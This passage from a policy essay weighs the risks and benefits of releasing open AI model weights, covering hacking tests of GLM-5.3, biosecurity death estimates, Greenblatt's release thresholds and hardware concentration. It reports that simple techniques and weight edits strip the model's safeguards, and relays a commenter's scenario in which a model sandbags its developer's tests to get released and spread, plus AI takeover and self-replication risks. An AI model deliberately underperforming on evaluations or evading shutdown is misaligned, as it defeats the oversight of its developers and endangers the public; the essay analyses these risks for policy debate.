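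OpenAI was judging its own product, and it could test only the methods of attack it knew about in 2025. People can apply better methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

### Safeguards that remain after download

Much of the case for limits would disappear if users couldn't remove the safeguards that developers build into a model's weights. Training a model to refuse requests doesn't create a lasting safeguard, because the knowledge needed to answer them is still in the weights.

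One alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In October 2026, AISI reported a study of this method in open-weight protein models, which are biological models rather than chatbots. Filtering was effective and selective, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning. An attacker who has the missing data can train the model on it. This takes more expertise than removing a refusal, so filtering should stop many beginners. It gives less protection against a skilled group, and none against a beginner who downloads that group's modified copy.

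Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. Such methods broadly aim to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the network, so that a developer can publish the rest without it. He calls the work promising and treats it as a reason to test open models rather than assume they are unsafe.

Both methods work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised material on dangerous viruses without making a model much worse at most jobs. Removing the ability to attack software is much harder, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw needs a model that can find it and show that it is real.

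### GLM-5.3

The argument about hacking was a forecast until August 2026, when Z.AI released GLM-5.3, and it now concerns a particular model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI staged the release, withholding the weights for two weeks and then publishing them under a licence with few restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that Z.AI's precautions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

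Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights directly. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that this weakened the model's refusals but left it able to perform most of its normal tasks.

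Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, managed 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another test Kumari describes, the researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. It combined them into a working exploit after eight hours of computing. The work cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

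Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in finding Z.AI's model dangerous, so tests by others matter. In The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security firm Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. The model refused none of the offensive tasks. Baptista and Chen report Z.AI's own figures, which also show that the model is very capable, though it is well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks.

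| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI: finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Baptista and Chen |
| Z.AI: turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Baptista and Chen |
| Z.AI: attack-development tasks done in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Baptista and Chen |
| Anthropic: complete exploits (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Kumari |
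| Irregular: multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set | The Straits Times |

Z.AI and Anthropic evidently scored ExploitBench differently, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Each set is consistent with an open model that in August matched the best closed model from April but still trailed newer ones.

Some of the results probably overstate GLM-5.3's skill at finding new flaws. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested the model on finding flaws in open-source software, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model may therefore have recognised some flaws rather than discovered them. But attackers can still use a remembered flaw against anyone who has not fixed it. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3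 to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and chain them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer.

### What closed models can already do

Open models have trailed closed ones in hacking ability by several months, so tests of the best closed models give some warning of what people may soon be able to download. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no passwords for it. It had to take over the research division's systems by recovering an encoded administrator password. AISI planted no route to the goal and told the models only what the goal was.

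GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cyberattack test in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had expected no public model to complete the test in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours.

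The test conditions helped the models. A misconfigured router let them reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. One Windows protection was off, the network was smaller than a real company's, and no security staff were watching. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

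The models also ran without their safeguards. This makes the test unrealistic for a closed model, since OpenAI's ordinary customers get the model with safeguards. It would be the right assumption for an open model, because an attacker can remove them. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level of ability during 2027.

### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use the same models, and some security researchers think they will gain more than attackers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Defenders also have more to gain, he argues, because skilled and well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation by traditional means. He points out that AI has been good at deceiving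 people for several years without transforming attackers' operations. He wants closed models with strong hacking abilities to be widely available under monitoring, and American developers to release open models more aggressively.

The record of actual attacks so far gives him some support. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's 2026 review covered 337 incidents, and none of the AI use it observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attackers still exploited familiar weaknesses. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models.

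That last finding is weaker evidence for open release than it seems. Developers of closed models can detect criminals using their models, and they publish reports about it. Nobody can observe the use of downloaded models as well, so their misuse would be underreported even if it were common.

When Lambert wrote that a leak of Mythos would have been more or less fine, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed later in October, which some people called "Black October". By the end of the month, he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. The disclosures do not show that open models caused more attacks, since a disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first.

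After a flaw is found, however, someone must write a fix and every user must install it. Anthropic notes in a June 2026 summary of its research that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. If AI cuts the time needed to build an exploit from three weeks to one day, a company that patches after two weeks is exposed for 13 days instead of none, even if AI also helped the software's maker write the patch. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Large companies may manage this. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, and those with old systems and little money to fall behind.

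Defenders' need for access is therefore a poor argument for releasing a model to everyone on the same day, though it is a good argument against withholding the model entirely. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that the programme's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. The programme's weakness is that Anthropic chose the members. Hospitals and small software projects that were not chosen had no such model of their own until the release of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues acknowledge can also help defenders.

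The head start lasted about four months in this case, compared with the two weeks that Z.AI gave its own partners. Four months is long enough to repair a lot of important software but far too short to prepare for a new pandemic virus. A limit meant to prevent biological attacks would therefore have to last much longer, and only a few groups would have access to the model during that time.

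## The case for open release up to a capability threshold

Some people who take both dangers seriously propose that developers publish model weights up to a capability threshold and keep the weights of more capable models private. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the most explicit cost-benefit case for such a threshold in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025). He would set it above the point at which an open model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, even though he expects such models to cause many deaths.

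### Greenblatt's estimate

Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Opus 4, could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Shortly afterwards, Greenblatt estimated that if people could download a model that really had this ability, there would be about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than in a world where all such models are closed and have good safeguards.

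Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million and thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, so "somewhat more" must mean roughly three times as much, unless deadlier pandemics account for part of the difference.

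Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which allows for the wider economic damage of a pandemic and gives a yearly loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The world economy produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so to offset that loss, open release would have to raise world GDP by about 0.1% to 1% compared with selling access to the same model. He doubts that the gain is that large, so on these grounds alone he would consider the release harmful.

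An estimate like this is hard to check against events. If the extra risk is 0.33% a year, there is a 98% chance that five years will pass without an extra pandemic.

### How the estimate compares with others

A LessWrong commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* thought Greenblatt's 0.1% figure was too low and asked how he had arrived at it. The post gives no derivation, only a footnote that relevant experts hold similar views. When Vasco Grilo asked on another forum whether anyone had modelled these deaths, Greenblatt replied that formal models based on expert surveys existed, but he thought they were not yet public.

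*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the danger from lone attackers and very small groups by multiplying the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. It estimates that AI that coached people through both the laboratory work and the attack plan would raise the number who could make a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000, and that fewer than one in a million of them would try in any year.

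*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports 46 experts' estimates of how biosecurity risk would change if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, though most of the experts had expected this only after 2030.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance without the AI ability | With it | Added deaths a year |
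|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Pandemic like Covid-19 | not given | about 0.33 points higher | 100,000 |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | not given |

Righetti estimates a larger added risk of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but a much smaller expected death toll, because the typical epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people rather than 30 million. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year. The uncertainty is large even without virus discovery, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths that easily includes Greenblatt's figure.

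All these estimates assume that AI gives practical help, and the best direct test so far found none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks that model the steps of building a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 5.2% of novices with AI completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% with only the internet. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

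AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The harder step seems to be turning good answers into successful lab work. However, the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's models would help.

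Another commenter pointed out that terrorists rarely try to kill as many people as they can, although cheap ways of doing great damage already exist. Greenblatt agreed that this substantially reduces the risk. But he thought it was hard to be confident that no one even slightly competent would try, and a few attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this low. He also worried that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do.

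### What open release might gain in return

Greenblatt accepts this downside because he thinks a much larger danger comes later. He estimates a roughly 30% chance that AI systems take over, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, mostly through such a takeover. Open models might reduce that danger by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

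Researchers who have the weights can study a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and examine the calculations inside the network as it produces an answer. Customers of a closed model can usually do neither. OpenAI told the US government that openly released weights had helped academic research on the internals of AI models.

On Greenblatt's estimate, five years of open release would cause 500,000 deaths. If AI is later expected to kill 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, open release would need to reduce that death toll by only about 0.03% to save as many lives as it took. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, the reduction would have to be about 6%, which would be a large effect for outside research and public awareness to have.

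On Greenblatt's figures, the case for open release depends far more on whether it makes a takeover less likely at all than on whether it causes 12,000 or 100,000 deaths a year. He says he does not fully justify the claim that it does. He acknowledges that open models could also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If that effect even slightly outweighed the help to safety research, open release would cause deaths both now and later.

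One commenter thought Greenblatt had overestimated the research benefit, because safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the largest ones closed without losing much research. Small models would also reach dangerous levels of ability later, and leaving virology out of their training would do less commercial harm. Someone who appears to be Greenblatt replied that people do use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to somewhat larger ones, and that there was a substantial chance of further open models "basically not mattering".

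The objection is still a good one. Few university groups could run Kimi K3, which is 40 times the size of that Llama model. Greenblatt agrees that the benefit of open weights would be much lower if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

### Neither supporting nor opposing release

Greenblatt thinks releasing such models is probably beneficial overall, but he does not campaign for it. He calls release "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He also thinks a company that released one would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

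He also advises people who mainly fear an AI takeover not to campaign against these releases, because the releases probably help them and opposing them would make enemies of the many people who like open models. He is unconvinced that fighting early releases would set a useful precedent for stopping more dangerous ones. He wants people to press companies to keep their existing safety promises, test their models properly and be honest about the results. If a company has promised not to release a model above a certain level, he thinks it should keep that promise or publicly explain why it is changing its policy.

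He wants developers of open models to remove virology data from training, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says that choosing training data carefully makes safeguards about ten times harder to remove, but current methods still fail after at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Greenblatt expects more from compulsory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which he thinks could remove most of the risk from amateurs. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but would fall to 0.4% with DNA screening, closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. Because they judged these measures together, the survey can't show how much of the reduction requires closed weights. If screening accounts for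 most of it, governments could make open release much safer without restricting it.

### Where release turns harmful

Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful overall once models can significantly speed up AI research, which he puts at perhaps 1.5 times faster progress in algorithms. He expects the same once models can replicate autonomously, meaning that they can copy themselves, obtain computing power and keep running without human help. He thinks release is also probably harmful once models can greatly speed up research into new biological weapons, though he is less certain about this threshold than the one for AI research. He also opposes releases that reveal important new training methods to competitors.

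He might support open release of very capable models if researchers had basically solved misalignment, depending on how dangerous biological misuse was by then. If he were confident that governments and companies would handle future risks well, he would be less inclined to support releasing the less capable models discussed above, because there would be less future danger for their release to reduce.

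The best closed models have probably passed the AI research threshold. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that AI was credibly speeding up algorithmic progress, but it was hard to tell by how much. By November it had investigated Anthropic from the inside. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra speed, it has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

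This estimate measures overall progress, which also depends on computing power, while Greenblatt's threshold concerns only algorithms. The estimate also concerns a company using its own unreleased models. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, had not crossed its own threshold for speeding up AI research. Zvi disputes that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for an open model. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put it perhaps three to five months behind the best closed models, and Zvi's *On Kimi K3* estimated the gap at at least four months and probably six. If the gap stays about the same, open models could pass this threshold in 2027.

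The evidence on replication is more limited. An open model's weights are already public, so it would not need to steal them, but it would still have to break into or pay for computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes research on an AI worm, an agent that spreads from one computer to another. The worm's full attack succeeded about 37% of the time. GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits on its own suggests that open models have some of the necessary skills, but it does not show that one could keep running for long while people tried to shut it down.

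AI models still seem to be below the threshold for new biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below its second, higher biology threshold. In its tests, no research proposal that experts developed with the model scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology research at the think tank RAND, says that most dangerous thresholds in biology "have not yet been crossed".

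Open models may already have reached the lower level, at which Greenblatt expects 100,000 deaths a year. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra reports that the open models her team tested were quite comparable to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She adds that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the biological agent.

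### Whether anyone would notice the threshold

A threshold only works if someone tests the model before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed testing standards, and most met none. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers hacking, not biology or replication.

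In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable tests.

Greenblatt guessed that companies and governments would be somewhat unlikely to deliberately release models that had passed his thresholds, though he allowed that they might underestimate what a model can do. A LessWrong commenter described how such a mistake could end in extinction. A dangerous model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, so that the developer releases it and it can then spread on its own. Malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss might expose some hidden abilities, but a developer could not be sure it had found them all.

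### Giving more weight to concentrated power

Power concentration plays almost no role in Greenblatt's calculation. He mentions in one sentence that greater public awareness would also reduce the risk of people using AI to carry out a coup, but he does not count the value of a model that no company or government can withdraw. A commenter who came closer to that argument objected that safety warnings conveniently leave AI under the control of "a small cartel" and compared the warnings to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption.

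Counting the value of open weights as a check on power would strengthen the case for release and change which releases matter. Small models may be enough for most safety research, but they are a poor substitute for a frontier model when a supplier cuts off access. Better access for safety researchers would not provide the same check, because the company could revoke it. Even solving misalignment would not remove the risk of concentrated power, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner could make a would-be dictator more powerful.

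The hardest case is the AI research threshold. Greenblatt thinks release becomes harmful at that point because it would spread the ability to build still more dangerous systems. But if only one company has a model that speeds up its research, it can use that model to move further ahead. Someone who fears this might accept a higher threshold for open release, or keep the threshold and insist that several independent organisations have such models.

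## Whether released weights spread power when computing hardware is concentrated

An organisation that downloads a model's weights still needs expensive chips to run them. If power over AI depends mainly on hardware, publishing weights may spread that power much less than defenders of open release expect.

### Amodei's argument from scaling laws

In his reply to Baker on 15 August 2026, Amodei argued that AI by its nature tends to concentrate power, whether or not governments regulate it. He blamed scaling laws, which *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes as the tendency of a model's performance to improve as its developer puts more resources into building it. Amodei thinks open weights help somewhat but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift power to whoever has the most chips. He thinks this is roughly the frontier developers,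 and perhaps the hardware makers.

Hardware matters both for training the next model and for running the current one. Publishing a model today does nothing to stop the company with the most chips from training a better one tomorrow. And the amount of work an organisation gets from a model depends on how many copies it can run:

total work = work per copy × number of copies

Open release lets everyone get the same work from each copy of a model, but it doesn't change how many copies they can run. Suppose each copy needs 32 chips. A company with 320,000 chips can run 10,000 copies, while a university with 32 chips can run one.

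Whether this difference matters depends on the task. One copy is enough to translate a law or check a minister's figures, so the university loses nothing by having fewer copies than the company. If the two are racing to find flaws in the same software, the company has a huge advantage.

The argument serves Anthropic's interests, since it makes open release look like a weaker check on companies such as Anthropic. But some advocates of openness accept the premise. Konwinski writes that frontier-scale computing is increasingly scarce, so his proposed research commons would need its own computing resources.

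### The replies from Sacks and LeCun

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, answered Amodei in nine posts, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of a report by The Decoder. Kahn quotes him as saying that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks mostly attacked regulation, predicting that models would wait in long queues for a federal agency's approval while China ignored such rules. Neither Kahn nor TechFeed reports him addressing who owns the chips.

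Sacks had made a more relevant argument a year earlier, when Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he saw five major American companies competing vigorously at the frontier, though he added that this could change. If the owners of the hardware compete, customers can play them off against each other. But this protection comes from their rivalry and would exist even if all five companies kept their weights private.

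*On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech that Yann LeCun gave at the United Nations two months before Amodei's post. LeCun argued that people will soon get almost all their information through AI assistants. He thinks democracy and cultural diversity will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply those assistants. He wants open models that each country or group can fine-tune to its own language and values, for the same reason that societies need a varied press.

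Amodei's argument does little to weaken the case that released weights let countries adapt models to their own values. Fine-tuning takes far less hardware than training a model from scratch, and a country can have an assistant that reflects its values without running as many copies as OpenAI does.

Training is harder to spread. LeCun conceded that language models need "enormous amounts" of computing power to build and of memory to run. He supports Project Tapestry, whose partners would train a shared model on their own machines and exchange model parameters while keeping their data private. This could use scattered hardware, but the partners would still need a lot of it in total and would have to coordinate training between sites. LeCun thinks such a project could eventually beat the closed models, but Tapestry held its first workshop only in May 2026.

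He also compared AI to the early internet. In the late 1990s, people who wanted to run a website had to buy proprietary machines from companies such as Sun Microsystems, until cheap, ordinary computers running open-source software became good enough to replace them. Cheap computers may also become good enough to run models at any given level of ability, but the most capable models keep getting larger.

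### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how much hardware a large open model needs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of which Moonshot stores at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights should take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Many accelerators, the chips that run AI models, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could hold the 1,400 gigabytes of weights.

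In practice, Kimi K3 needs more accelerators than its file size suggests. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, measured the files at 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill 20 accelerators. Hyperstack had to use 32, because the software splits each layer of the model equally across 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 chips, and 16 did not have enough memory. Newer chips have more memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for organisations serving many users.

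Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a full year, at a discount rate for machines the company can take back when it needs them. Buying them would cost about $800,000 at the $25,000 per chip implied by Solaiman and colleagues' estimate. A government, a bank or a large university can afford these amounts, but a local newspaper or an activist group usually can't. Renting the same machines for one eight-hour day costs only $512, so many more people could afford to use them occasionally, if they have the skill to set them up.

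One such installation doesn't serve many people. Hyperstack's server accepted at most 49 requests at once. Its working memory held about 140,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), or fewer than 3,000 per request when all 49 were running. A ministry with thousands of staff would need many more chips.

Hobbyists are looking for cheaper ways to run large models. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, proposes running it on older servers with ordinary memory. This would probably be slow, but someone working alone on sensitive documents might accept that.

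### How hosting companies change the answer

Most users can use the model through a company that has already paid for the hardware. When Moonshot published the weights, Willison counted seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a newspaper that submitted 20 million tokens of leaked documents and received a million tokens of analysis would pay $75.

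The main weakness in Amodei's argument is that running a frontier model takes much less hardware than training one, so many companies can run a model even if only a few may be able to train it. If one host refuses a customer, reads their requests or raises the price, the customer can move to another host and keep using the same model.

Moonshot's licence weakens this protection. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud company that resells models earns more than the licence's $20 million threshold, so it must reach an agreement with Moonshot before it can host Kimi K3. Moonshot can therefore still influence who sells access and on what terms. A commenter on Hugging Face thinks this explains why the hosts' prices were so similar. Prices from the first days are weak evidence, since hosts may have copied Moonshot's price at launch. A less restrictive licence would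 make the hosts more independent of Moonshot.

### Market shares and prices

If open models limit the power of closed suppliers, customers should be using them, or at least paying less for closed models because open ones exist. The evidence on use is mixed, and most of it comes from organisations with an interest in the result.

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) gives a widely quoted figure for concentration among closed suppliers. Its author, who works for the open-model company Reflection, took the figure from Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the rival investment firm a16z, measures spending instead. The main figures for open models come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open source. Business Standard (2026) traces Mozilla's usage figure to traffic on OpenRouter, and NeuronFeed's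 *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* reports a more recent usage figure.

| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US enterprises' production use through APIs | Three providers: about 88% | World Economic Forum |
| Enterprises' production use, mid-2025 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | Menlo Ventures |
| Enterprises' spending on models | OpenAI: about 56% | a16z |
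| Tokens on OpenRouter, late 2025 | Open models: nearly a third | Business Standard |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, mid-2026 | Open models: more than half | NeuronFeed |
| Revenue from AI models | Open models: 4% | Mozilla |

These figures can all be roughly right. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, and many of them choose cheap ones for jobs that use a lot of text. Business Standard notes that open models lead there in tokens but not in requests. Large companies, by contrast, still struggle to get open models into production, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. Mozilla's "third" therefore describes one marketplace better than it describes AI use worldwide. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report for a share of only 20%.

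If open models processed a third of all tokens for 4% of the revenue, they would earn about a twelfth as much per token as closed models. If they processed 20% of tokens for the same revenue, they would earn about a sixth as much. Either way, customers pay much less for open models, but the developers of those models have much less money to train the next ones.

Prices are probably better evidence of open models' influence than market shares. According to Business Standard, Mozilla found that the cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek, whose low prices forced competitors to respond. Better chips and software must also explain some of the fall, but if Mozilla is even partly right, open releases have reduced closed suppliers' power over customers who never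 used an open model.

But many of those customers seem reluctant to switch providers. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports Menlo's finding that only 11% of teams had switched in the previous year. A company that has never tried another model may struggle to switch quickly, even if it could download a good one.

### Development, provision and control

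Releasing a model's weights most changes who can provide the model, since other companies can then host it and sell access. How much this spreads power depends on whether the hosts are independent. Seven hosts that rent their machines from one cloud company could all lose them at once, and might all be subject to the same government's orders.

Releasing weights does least to spread the ability to develop new models. Outsiders can adapt a released model and learn from it, but *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by pgasawa, argues that building a frontier model takes data, talent and computing power on a scale that is increasingly out of reach, while the financial return on open models is uncertain. Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but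 someone has to pay for the hardware and electricity that training uses. Artzi adds that if claims that open developers distill closed models are true, open developers are partly relying on training that closed companies paid for. In that case, open models might improve more slowly if closed developers found a way to prevent distillation.

Releasing weights gives users some control, because they can decide what a downloaded model does and refuse changes. But Krikorian argues that power is moving from the model to the software around it, which determines what an AI agent can access, remember and do. He compares users of that software to farmers who owned their tractors while the manufacturer controlled the tractors' software. For example, a company could run an open model inside an assistant that stores years of a customer's records in a format no other program can read. Even if the customer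 downloaded the model, they could not leave the assistant without losing the use of those records.

### Corporate ownership

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, thinks both camps avoid the question of who owns AI. He compares the July letter on open weights with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter organised by employees of AI companies that asks the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. Scott argues that the open-weights letter would embed AI deeper in the economy, while *Pacing the Frontier* could make a small circle of companies indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules. In his view, both lead to the same two-tier arrangement.

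Scott and Amodei partly agree here. Publishing weights does not change who owns the data centres, and a hospital that runs an open model on rented machines still pays the machines' owner. Artzi notes that Nvidia stands to gain when many organisations train and run models but none is strong enough to design its own chips. Open release could therefore weaken the model companies while strengthening their main supplier.

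Amodei proposes rules that limit what the frontier companies can do, while Scott suspects those companies would shape the rules. The risk Scott describes is real, but his criticism makes the two approaches look more alike than they are for AI users. A customer who can move the same model to another host has a protection that a customer of a closed model lacks, even if shareholders own both hosts.

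### When release moves real power

Releasing weights shifts the most power to people who need fairly little computing and can get it from several independent sources. A newspaper investigating a government is a good example, if at least one hosting provider is outside that government's reach. So is a business that wants to resist a supplier's demands, if it has already tested a replacement and can move its records.

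Releasing weights shifts much less power in a contest that depends on how much computing each side has, such as a race to build the next generation of AI. The organisation that gains most may be one with many chips but no good model of its own. A cloud company in that position could become a serious competitor to the frontier developers, which would spread power among large organisations without giving much to anyone else. An authoritarian government in the same position could run far more copies of the model than its citizens could.

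## How the pace of AI progress changes the trade-off

A released model stops improving on the day of its release, even for an organisation with enough hardware to run it. How long the model remains a useful check on closed developers depends on how fast those developers improve their own models. Fast progress might also make a release more dangerous, an argument people were making years before ChatGPT.

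### The takeoff argument of 2015 and 2016

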